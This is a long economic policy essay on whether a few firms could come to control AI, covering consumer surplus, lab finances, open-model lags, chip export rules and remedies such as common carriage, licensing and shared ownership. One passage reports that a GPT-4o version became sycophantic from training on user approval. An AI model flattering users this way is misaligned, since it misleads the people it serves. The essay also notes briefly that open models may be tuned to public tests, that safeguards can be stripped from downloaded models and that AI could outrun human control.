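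*What AI is actually worth*, a post on a personal blog, argues that the true figure is nearer $25 billion. Its strongest point is that people demand about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, on average across many studies. Dividing by seven is enough to produce roughly the post's figure. Some of its other objections are weaker. The post notes that users could turn to Google Search or Wikipedia instead, but survey respondents would have kept both, so their answers should already allow for this. It also suggests multiplying by the $11 median, which gives $16 billion, but the median describes a typical user and the total has to include enthusiasts.

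The blog also points out that in February 2026 only about 6 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it, although the cheapest plan it mentions cost $20 a month. That could still be consistent with a value of $124.50, because people who don't subscribe still get the free version. Their choice shows that the paid version isn't worth $20 a month more to them than the free one, but not what they would pay if the free one disappeared.

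Both sides' comparisons with revenue mismeasure the AI companies' share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out what businesses spend on AI, although almost half of their respondents use it for work. The blog includes business spending and concludes that AI companies now take in three or four times what consumers gain, but it leaves out whatever those businesses gain from using AI. Both also use revenue, which is much larger than profit.

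The survey does show how much a monopolist could try to take. Suppose one company owned every chatbot, ended the free versions and charged $500 a month, and people would pay as much for access as they said they would need to be paid to give it up. The company would keep 12 per cent of its users and collect about $83 billion a year, nearly half of the $172 billion. The other 88 per cent would lose access. Few people could afford that price, but the example shows that today's consumer surplus depends on companies continuing to offer AI free or cheaply.

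### What the companies keep

AI companies take in a great deal of money but keep little of it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers, which left a margin of 85 per cent. In a mature industry, a margin that high would suggest monopoly power. But Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models, and it also had to pay salaries.

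| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Yearly rate of about $50 billion in November 2026 |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion when it went public | $1.25 trillion in its latest fundraising |

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's loss followed its first operating profit a quarter earlier and included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. The company also said that lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue has been flat for two months, partly because its latest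 model disappointed customers. Anthropic's business customers can also usually leave at short notice. Neither company's position resembles Bell's in 1890, when its customers had no other supplier.

Suppliers receive much of what customers pay AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, well over half its revenue. If chips or data centres stay scarce, their owners could keep more of the gains from AI than the companies that build the models.

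Investors nonetheless expect large profits. In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together worth less than $1 trillion, which Smith (2025), in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, took as a sign that investors expected competition to keep profits down. The valuations have since risen well beyond that. Landymore (2026) reports Anthropic's valuation in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and the company's shares had gained another 45 per cent by early December. 박 (2026) reports OpenAI's valuation in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

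To justify a value of $1.5 trillion at a 10 per cent return, a company has to earn $150 billion a year in profit indefinitely. If its profits fell by 20 per cent a year, they would have to start at $450 billion. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, so its shareholders must expect it to grow a great deal and keep its position. They may be overlooking how far prices fall when something scarce becomes plentiful.

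Even if they are right, the owners' share could be small. World output is more than $100 trillion a year. If AI raised it by a tenth, a company earning $150 billion a year would receive about 1.5 per cent of the gain, less than Nordhaus's average. The public could therefore receive nearly all the benefit despite high valuations, though the company would still have a lot of money to spend on politics.

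These accounts come from companies trying to overtake one another, and a monopolist could keep more of its revenue. After paying to run its models and develop new ones, Anthropic had about $4.2 billion of its first-half revenue left for everything else. Without the $9.7 billion it spent on research computing, it would have had about $13.9 billion. An AGI owner that no longer feared being overtaken could cut most of its spending on research computing and raise its prices.

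## Will one or a few firms control AI?

Every AI developer still risks being overtaken. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the market, and anyone can download models about as good as those the three companies sold a few months earlier. If this competition lasts, the history of Bell and the railroads matters much less for AI, because buyers will have alternatives. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether it will last.

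### The case for concentration

Before ChatGPT appeared, Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI applications may meet the cost condition for a natural monopoly. Developing a model is expensive but answering one more question costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as more people use the model. Narechania limited the claim to applications with very high development and computing costs and strong network effects, which occur when each new user makes a product better for the others.

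In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) make a similar argument about large language models. A company first pays to train a general model. For Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, the computing alone cost about $130 million. The company then pays much less to adapt the model to each use, and very little for each answer. Since one model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in computer code, the company can spread the training cost over many products as well as many customers.

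High training costs don't rule out competition if the market is large enough. Suppose customers pay AI companies a total of R a year after running costs, and each company has to spend F a year to stay at the frontier. Then, roughly,

number of firms the market can support = R / F

If R is $100 billion and F is $20 billion, there is room for five firms. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. If F triples every year while R only doubles, there is room for three firms after the first year, two after the second, and one after the third. If R also triples, there is still room for five. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster. In an interview summarised in *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, Narechania also allows for a "natural oligopoly", where costs leave room for only a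 few firms.

Korinek and Vipra worry that AI will follow the path of internet platforms. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, hoping to outlast the others. Most gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. AI showed signs of a similar shake-out in 2024, when Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid it $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with two other start-ups. Newcomers also struggle to hire, because the best researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power.

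*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that the company with the first popular AI product can gain "an insurmountable lead" through data. The company receives real questions from customers before its competitors do and can use them to improve its model, which attracts more customers and more questions.

They also note that one or a few firms dominate the industries that AI developers depend on. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2022, TSMC had 58.5 per cent of the market for making chips designed by other companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and some of their customers have said they would not switch even for a 20 per cent discount. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications, so it could favour its own products over those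 of a start-up that depends on it at every stage.

### Why followers might keep up

Goldstein and Salib accept that training a model is expensive and producing answers is cheap, but deny that this makes AI a natural monopoly. They argue that a market can outgrow a natural monopoly, as in Joskow's example, so whether AI is one depends on the size of the fixed cost relative to the market. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

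This is the weakest step in their argument, because a company must also pay for failed training runs to stay at the frontier. Anthropic spent about 60 per cent of its revenue on computing for research and new models in the first half of 2026. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses to investment in growth, but companies need most of this spending just to remain leaders, since one that stopped investing would soon fall behind.

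Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers is better. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI that every eight months, better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by that estimate, matching it 21 months later should have cost about $16 million. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, which was better than GPT-4. Critics pointed out that this figure leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

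Followers also benefit because performance improves slowly with computing power. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing cuts a model's errors by 11 per cent. A company that spends a tenth as much on computing will then make about 12 per cent more errors. If the expensive model makes an error on 1 per cent of steps, it will complete a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the cheaper model. Many customers would accept the lower success rate for a lower price.

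Goldstein and Salib illustrate the point by imagining that the cost of laying railroad track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. If the first company spent $100 million on a line, a competitor could build an identical line for $12.5 million two years later, or about $4.4 million after three years. The second line would still be wasteful, since the first could carry all the traffic, but it would waste little money. The first company could charge monopoly prices only until a competitor built the cheaper line.

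The competitor would still lose its $4.4 million if the two companies cut their prices to the cost of running trains. Goldstein and Salib therefore add that the competitor would need to offer a slightly better or different service. They think AI companies can do this, because some people prefer Claude's manner and others prefer ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at mathematics while another is better at programming.

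The comparison also overlooks that a railroad's customers want to reach the same towns every year, while many AI customers want whatever the newest model can do. By the time a follower has matched the leader's old model, the leader has released one with new abilities. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter article from Interconnects, argues that the long-term success of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Followers keep the price of old abilities low, but the leader can still charge a high price for new ones.

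### Do users' data give the leader an advantage?

Until late 2024, according to Goldstein and Salib, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more and more human writing. They now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many hard problems with answers that a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right answers. Doing this well requires engineers who can design good problems, but it may not require many users. Too much data from users can even make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI found that one version of GPT-4o had become sycophantic, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to too much training on what users liked.

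Narechania and Sitaraman draw nearly the opposite conclusion, listing reinforcement learning among the methods that may give the first company an especially large advantage. The disagreement is about where the practice problems come from. Engineers can write mathematics problems without any customers, but realistic practice for an electrician is harder to invent, and a company might need to watch electricians work. Goldstein and Salib think those electricians would be more like paid teachers than users, so a newcomer could hire them too.

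For now the evidence favours Goldstein and Salib. Even Korinek and Vipra, who fear concentration, say that user data is not the main source of better models. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, calls fears that control of data will lead to monopoly "unjustified and overstated". But user data could become more important as more people use AI for long tasks at work, since their corrections would show a developer where its model fails. Interconnects identifies one technical area where closed developers could gain a clear lead over open ones, possibly by training directly on users' feedback.

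### The market in late 2026

Goldstein and Salib point out that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. It had money and computing power, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. OpenAI's early lead didn't last either. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft received 69 per cent of spending on generative AI in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI.

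Google has since caught up. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that in September Google matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of abilities, scoring 23 points more than Google's last comparable model. Google took first place four weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but held it for less than three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had passed Google by 18 November, when Google released its fourth model in seven weeks.

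Companies outside the top three can also win on particular kinds of work. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,609 on a test of office tasks, behind models from three other developers. One of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 1,678. The test uses Elo ratings, and on the usual Elo scale a 69-point gap means that Kimi's work would win about 60 per cent of direct comparisons with Gemini's. A week later, Moonshot let anyone download the model.

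This is strong evidence that no company controls AI now, but weaker evidence that newcomers can still enter, because Google recovered with the help of its own chips, data centres and other businesses. Korinek and Vipra mention a better example of a newcomer, xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding in 2023, but its founder was Elon Musk. They conclude that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough, though almost no one can spend that much.

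### How far behind are open models?

People who can't afford to compete at the frontier can still use open-weight models, and several groups have tried to measure how far these lag behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly sold closed model first matched the best open model's score. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are secret.

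| Source | Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8–10 months |

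The longer lag on secret tests suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than in ordinary use. Their developers may have prepared for public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka's 93 days is therefore probably too short as a general estimate. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that.

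These comparisons cover only models that somebody outside the company can test. The leading labs have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that these labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, Google was offering it only to selected users. An unreleased model doesn't directly raise prices for the public, but its owner can use it for research.

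Companies can have business reasons to give away models that are expensive to train. Meta could afford to release its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, as Korinek and Vipra explain, and because the first was too far behind the frontier to sell well. Amazon, which released the best American open model on 1 December, may have a similar reason, since it rents out the computing power needed to run such models. A company can't take back a model it has published, but it can stop publishing new ones whenever that suits it better. If every company stopped, the existing open models would soon be out of date.

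### AI that speeds up AI research

The lead could become permanent if a better model helped its owner build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could let the leading laboratory keep pulling ahead, unless improvements become too hard to find too quickly.

Suppose the first generation of a model takes a year to build, and each generation helps build the next, cutting the time needed by a quarter. The second takes nine months, the third just under seven, and the seventh about two. A follower that starts four months late and works at the same pace always stays four months behind. Four months is a third of the time the first generation takes, but by the seventh it is long enough for the leader to complete two more. If the pattern continued forever, the leader would finish infinitely many generations within four years of starting. No real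 process could do that, but a few more generations would leave the follower selling a much worse product.

The lag in months can therefore stay the same while the difference in ability grows. Mozilla's figures show how. Closed models' task lengths have been doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open models can. If task lengths doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

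So far the record doesn't show a leader pulling away like this. Google closed a large gap in 2026, and Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can complete has been doubling faster than it has for closed models. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen, but only from three months to four. In early tests reported by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, which suggests that the strongest form of the loop hasn't started. If it does start, past changes of leader will be a poor guide to what happens next.

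Much would also depend on whether the leader sold its best model. If it did, competitors could use the model for their own research, which would help them keep up. Keeping the model private means giving up sales, so a company will be more willing to do it if it expects the head start to be worth more than those sales. Developers have already become more secretive about their methods. Korinek and Vipra report that most laboratories shared their findings quite freely before ChatGPT, and that newcomers have found it harder to catch up since they stopped.

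### Chips and governments

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, though they agree that these markets look much more concentrated than the market for models. In early 2024 Nvidia had an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, according to a bank report that Korinek and Vipra cite. Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take some of its business.

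A government can also decide who gets chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

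That would weaken one of the main checks on the American leaders. If an open model is two months behind when it comes out and its developer releases a new one every six months, the lag varies between two and eight months. With yearly releases, it varies between two and fourteen. Other open models would fill part of the gap, but on 3 December the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. China might also respond by making better chips of its own. Korinek and Vipra describe a $47.5 billion state fund for that purpose, although they were writing in 2024, when Chinese chipmakers were still well behind.

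Governments could also restrict open models directly. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Korinek and Vipra generally favour open release but accept that it might become too dangerous for sufficiently powerful models. Restrictions would make the public safer from terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, but frontier companies would lose their cheapest competitors.

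A government might also back a single national project. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state laboratory would win an all-out race, because engineers and chips are scarce and Meta has reportedly offered individual researchers $100 million. A government that refused to pay as much would probably fall behind. Government spending might also only replace private investment. Goldstein and Salib would still support a state laboratory that worked on something companies would probably neglect.

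Their objection assumes that the government would compete on equal terms. But it could merge the leading laboratories, or reserve the best chips for its chosen project, so that it would not have to outbid anyone. This is more than a remote possibility, because Carvalho explains that Washington might restrict competition to protect investment and stay ahead of China. The number of companies competing today offers little protection, since a law could reduce it to one.

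### Competition isn't the same as access

Even a market with several healthy competitors can leave most people without the best technology. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to a few companies early, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley. Korinek and Vipra say this put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. Google did much the same with its first two Gemini 4 models. The delays before wider release were short, but if AI progress became much faster, a delay of a few months could decide which companies in an industry survived.

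A monopolist can also sell cheaply to everyone. Bell eventually connected about nine in ten American homes. But its customers could use the telephone only on Bell's terms, and an AGI monopolist could likewise change its terms or withdraw its service. Open-weight models offer better protection against this, because people can keep running a copy they already have. Users still need chips or a cloud company to run it on, and some licences set limits. Llama's licence, for instance, requires Meta's permission for any application with more than 700 million users.

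Competition also limits prices more reliably than it limits power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 with an annual output of $672 trillion, where four AI companies each have annual revenue of $10 trillion. Fierce competition leaves each company only 1 per cent of that as profit, or $100 billion. Nearly all the gains go to other people, but Goldstein and Salib still describe the companies as "immensely powerful". A customer refused by one company could turn to the other three. But if a government ordered all four to refuse, or they adopted the same rules about whom to serve, the customer would be no better off than a farmer with only one railroad.

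## Could governments restrain an AGI owner as they restrained utilities?

If the public benefited from telephones, electricity and railroads because laws eventually limited their owners, an AGI monopoly would benefit the public only if laws could limit it too. Legislators would have to act before the owner became powerful enough to ignore them. They would also have to regulate a product that is much harder to inspect than a freight rate.

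### How long earlier limits took

Governments were slow to limit the older monopolies, even after many people had agreed that there was a problem.

| Problem | First attempt to deal with it | Limit that took hold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad rates | 1871, first Granger law | 1906, federal power to cap rates | 35 years |
| Bell's exclusive purchases from Western Electric | 1949, antitrust suit | 1984, breakup | 35 years |
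| Electric holding companies | 1905–1915, wave of state commissions | 1935, federal act | 20–30 years |
| Bell's ban on attached devices | 1948, Hush-a-Phone complaint | 1968, Carterfone ruling | Almost 20 years |
| Patents on COVID-19 vaccines | October 2020, request for a waiver | June 2022, narrow WTO agreement | 20 months |

AI is changing much faster than this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", meaning the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. That took 20 months, as long as the WTO needed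 for its vaccine agreement. If the trend lasted through one two-year term of Congress, time horizons would grow by a factor of

2^(24 / 3.6) ≈ 100

which would take them from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work.

The doubling rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. The models are also weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart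 with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's rate, a 41-fold gap is only about 19 months of progress, though Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

A law doesn't have to keep up with every doubling, since a duty to serve all customers could apply equally to a weak model and a strong one. Legislators have also started sooner than they did with railroads. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require frontier developers to disclose more about their models, adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. All three states acted within four years of ChatGPT's release, while American railroads had been running for about forty years before the first Granger law. But these laws mostly give officials information,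 and don't control who can use a model or what it costs.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

### Old remedies for a new product

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to use the tools that restrained networks and utilities. According to Goldstein and Salib's summary, the proposals include price controls, public options and new ways of governing AI companies. Narechania had argued earlier that if governments waited, they would face a stronger monopolist with more reason to fight them.

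A common-carriage law would make an AGI owner serve every lawful customer on the same published terms. The owner could not give one bank its newest model months before another bank, or cut off a start-up that competed with its own software. But Bell's duty to serve everyone did not extend to its rivals, and an AI law could leave a similar gap if its wording let the owner refuse developers who wanted to use the model to build a competing one.

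A duty to serve everyone also conflicts with safety. Such a duty would have prevented Anthropic from limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. The law could allow refusals on safety grounds, but an owner could then use safety as an excuse to keep out a competitor, much as Bell did with the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic funnel for telephones. Someone other than the owner would have to judge each refusal, and faster than the FCC, which took seven years to rule on the Hush-a-Phone.

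A more basic difficulty with price regulation is that Insull's formula of cost plus a reasonable profit requires the regulator to decide what counts as a cost. Anthropic spends about four times as much on computing for research and new models as it does on running its models for customers. A regulator that allowed only the running costs would cut prices by about 85 per cent and leave no money to develop the next model. If the regulator also allowed research costs and let the company earn a generous return on its chips, the company would have a reason to buy too many, just as electric utilities had a reason to overbuild. The cost of a given level of performance has also been falling by a factor of about 13 each year, so a price that was fair at the start of a year-long hearing would be about 13 times too high by the end.

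Goldstein and Salib think price and quality rules would be "especially pernicious", because the hope of profit drives innovation and the rules could leave customers with higher prices and worse products in the long run. They suggest that if AI companies did gain market power, the best response might be to do nothing, at least for now. Their argument is persuasive while several companies are overtaking one another, but much less so for a permanent AGI monopoly, because high prices mostly enrich the owner if no outsider can hope to displace it.

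But by the time that was clear, it might be too late to regulate. A legislature could avoid this by passing price rules early that would apply only once a single company had held most of the market for, say, two years. The rules would not affect today's competition, but a company nearing the threshold would have a strong reason to spend money trying to change the law.

Separation would bar the owner of a model from selling applications that compete with those of its customers, as the 1956 decree kept Bell out of other businesses. It would be hard to say where the model ends and the application begins. Carrying wheat was clearly a different business from growing it, but an AGI that drafts a contract on request is already doing a law firm's work. Separating the model business from the chip business would be easier, but it could reduce competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google,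 which makes both models and chips, is challenging Nvidia's near-monopoly in chips.

Separation would be most useful against an owner that wanted to keep its best system for itself. If the law barred the owner from software, consulting and drug development, it would have to sell access to the system to earn much from it.

In one respect, a court could break up an AGI company more easily than Bell, because every successor could take a complete copy of the model. But the successors would have to divide the chips and researchers, and each would have to pay the full cost of staying at the frontier. If the market could support only one frontier developer, the others would soon fail, merge or fall behind. The second case against Bell took ten years, and the Department of Defense pressed for a settlement. An AGI company that ran military systems would have at least as powerful an ally.

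### Sharing a dangerous model

Compulsory licensing helped new firms build on Bell's old patents, and a government could order an AGI owner to license its model's trained parameters. This would probably help competitors more than the Bell decree did, because a copied model works as soon as someone has enough chips to run it. A patent only describes an invention, so a licensee still needs engineers and a factory, which is partly why no copy of Moderna's vaccine reached the market in 2021.

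That also makes sharing more dangerous. Bell's transistor patent taught readers how to make a transistor, whereas anyone who obtains a model that can break into computer networks can start using it to do so. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about people customising downloaded models until few safeguards remain.

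Licensing only to a few careful companies would reduce the danger, but every extra copy gives thieves another target. Suppose each company that holds the model has a 2 per cent chance of losing it to thieves in any year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of n companies loses it is

1 − 0.98^n

This is 2 per cent with one company, about 10 per cent with five and about 33 per cent with twenty. The number of companies didn't matter for a telephone patent because the patent office had already published its contents.

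A regulator could instead make the owner let competitors use the model on the owner's computers, where the owner could watch for misuse, but the owner could still cut them off. Or the regulator could order the owner to publish its models once they were at least a year old, which would give defenders time to fix the weaknesses those models could exploit. Open-weight models are already only about four months behind the leading models, so for now this order would accomplish little, but it would become valuable if companies stopped publishing open models.

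### Public and shared ownership

A government could limit what an AGI owner charges by offering a good open model at cost, even if that model fell short of the frontier. Customers could switch to it whenever the owner charged too much. The Rural Electrification Administration did something similar for farms. Competing at the frontier would be far more expensive, since Anthropic is spending at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year on research computing alone.

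If a government took over the only AGI instead, it would replace a private monopoly with a public one that voters might have little control over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

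Bostrom would rather keep AGI in private companies and let the whole world invest in them. In one version, a single "AGI Corp" based in the United States sells shares to individuals, funds and governments everywhere, perhaps capping any one country at 20 per cent. Only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI may buy the shares that carry extra votes. The American government can still block unsafe products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes. The company can put data centres in several countries to make it harder to seize. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies and does not choose between the two.

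He argues that property law is better tested than any institution invented for AGI, and that rival countries would be less likely to sabotage or race against a company they partly owned. The plan is also close to current practice, so the people who now hold power might accept it. He compares its fairness with that of a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they owned the project in equal shares and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be

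1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. But most people in poor countries would own almost nothing either way. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

Those buyers would have to pay the market price, which reduces the benefit. If investors value a company at $1.5 trillion because they expect it to earn $150 billion a year, a charity that buys 1 per cent of it for $15 billion receives $1.5 billion a year. That is the ordinary return it could have earned elsewhere. The founders and early investors have already taken the gain that investors expect from AGI. New shareholders do better only if the company is more profitable than investors expected.

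The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward the people who increased the danger from AI by racing to build it. Bostrom replies that it could be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the incentives society gave them, and that moral criticism is a better response. Other critics doubt that any government could credibly promise never to seize the most powerful company in the world. Bostrom treats this as a reason the plan might not happen rather than an objection to its merits.

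In the single-company version, the government might waive antitrust law and keep advanced chips from competitors. Bell made its major concessions in 1913, 1956 and 1982 because it faced antitrust cases. A government that had given up antitrust, nationalisation and special taxes could still pass safety laws, but it would have much less to threaten AGI Corp with.

A windfall clause would commit a company to sharing only its extreme profits, without changing who owns it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020 as a promise that AI companies would make before anyone knew which of them would succeed. Suppose a company agrees to give away 20 per cent of any yearly profit above 1 per cent of world output, or about $1 trillion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $150 billion, but on a profit of $3 trillion it would owe $400 billion, about $50 for every person alive.

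Companies might agree to the promise now because such profits are unlikely. Enforcing it against a company that rich would be harder. The company could also avoid reporting a profit by spending the money on more chips or by using its AGI for its own purposes instead of selling the results. Even if it paid in full, the clause would give the public money but no say over the system.

### Companies that ask for regulation

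In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its own successors could outrun people's ability to control it. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House safety accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, independent audits and board oversight among the commitments, and reports that the White House was considering making them binding. No law had followed by the start of December.

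*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Companies would also have to wait, for 60 to 90 days according to VandeHei and Allen, before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

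On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise them as companies demonstrated adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies themselves decide when their safeguards are adequate, but too harsh if an outside body decides.

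David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but 2.5 times the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

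They have historical reasons to worry. Insull campaigned for state commissions and Vail offered to accept them, and both wanted protection from competitors in return. Investors may also have seen Amodei's plan as harmless to his company. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. AT&T's shares had also risen while its lenient 1956 settlement was being worked out, but one morning's trading in a volatile new share is much weaker evidence than AT&T's gain.

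Unlike Insull, Amodei does not ask for an exclusive territory or a guaranteed profit. Insull wanted state regulation partly to escape city politicians, whereas Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas. He also says that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

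The railroads are a more worrying comparison because they wanted permission to coordinate so that they could share traffic and keep rates up. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Congress could let AI companies agree on safety tests and waiting periods while forbidding any agreement on prices or customers. But companies that jointly delay their new models still face less pressure to cut the prices of their old ones.

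Shared safety limits need not protect the leading companies, however, if they apply only to those companies. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would impose a waiting period and limit the share of computing power that a company may use for frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it covers only developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year. The hypothetical $50 million in compliance costs would be less than 5 per cent of a covered company's research spending, and a start-up below that threshold would pay nothing.

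A waiting period could also stop a temporary lead from becoming permanent. In the earlier example of models that speed up their own development, a follower four months behind the leader was almost two generations behind by the seventh generation. If every company had to wait 75 days before starting the next generation, the seventh would take about four and a half months instead of two, and the follower would be less than one generation behind. The real effect would be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models during the wait.

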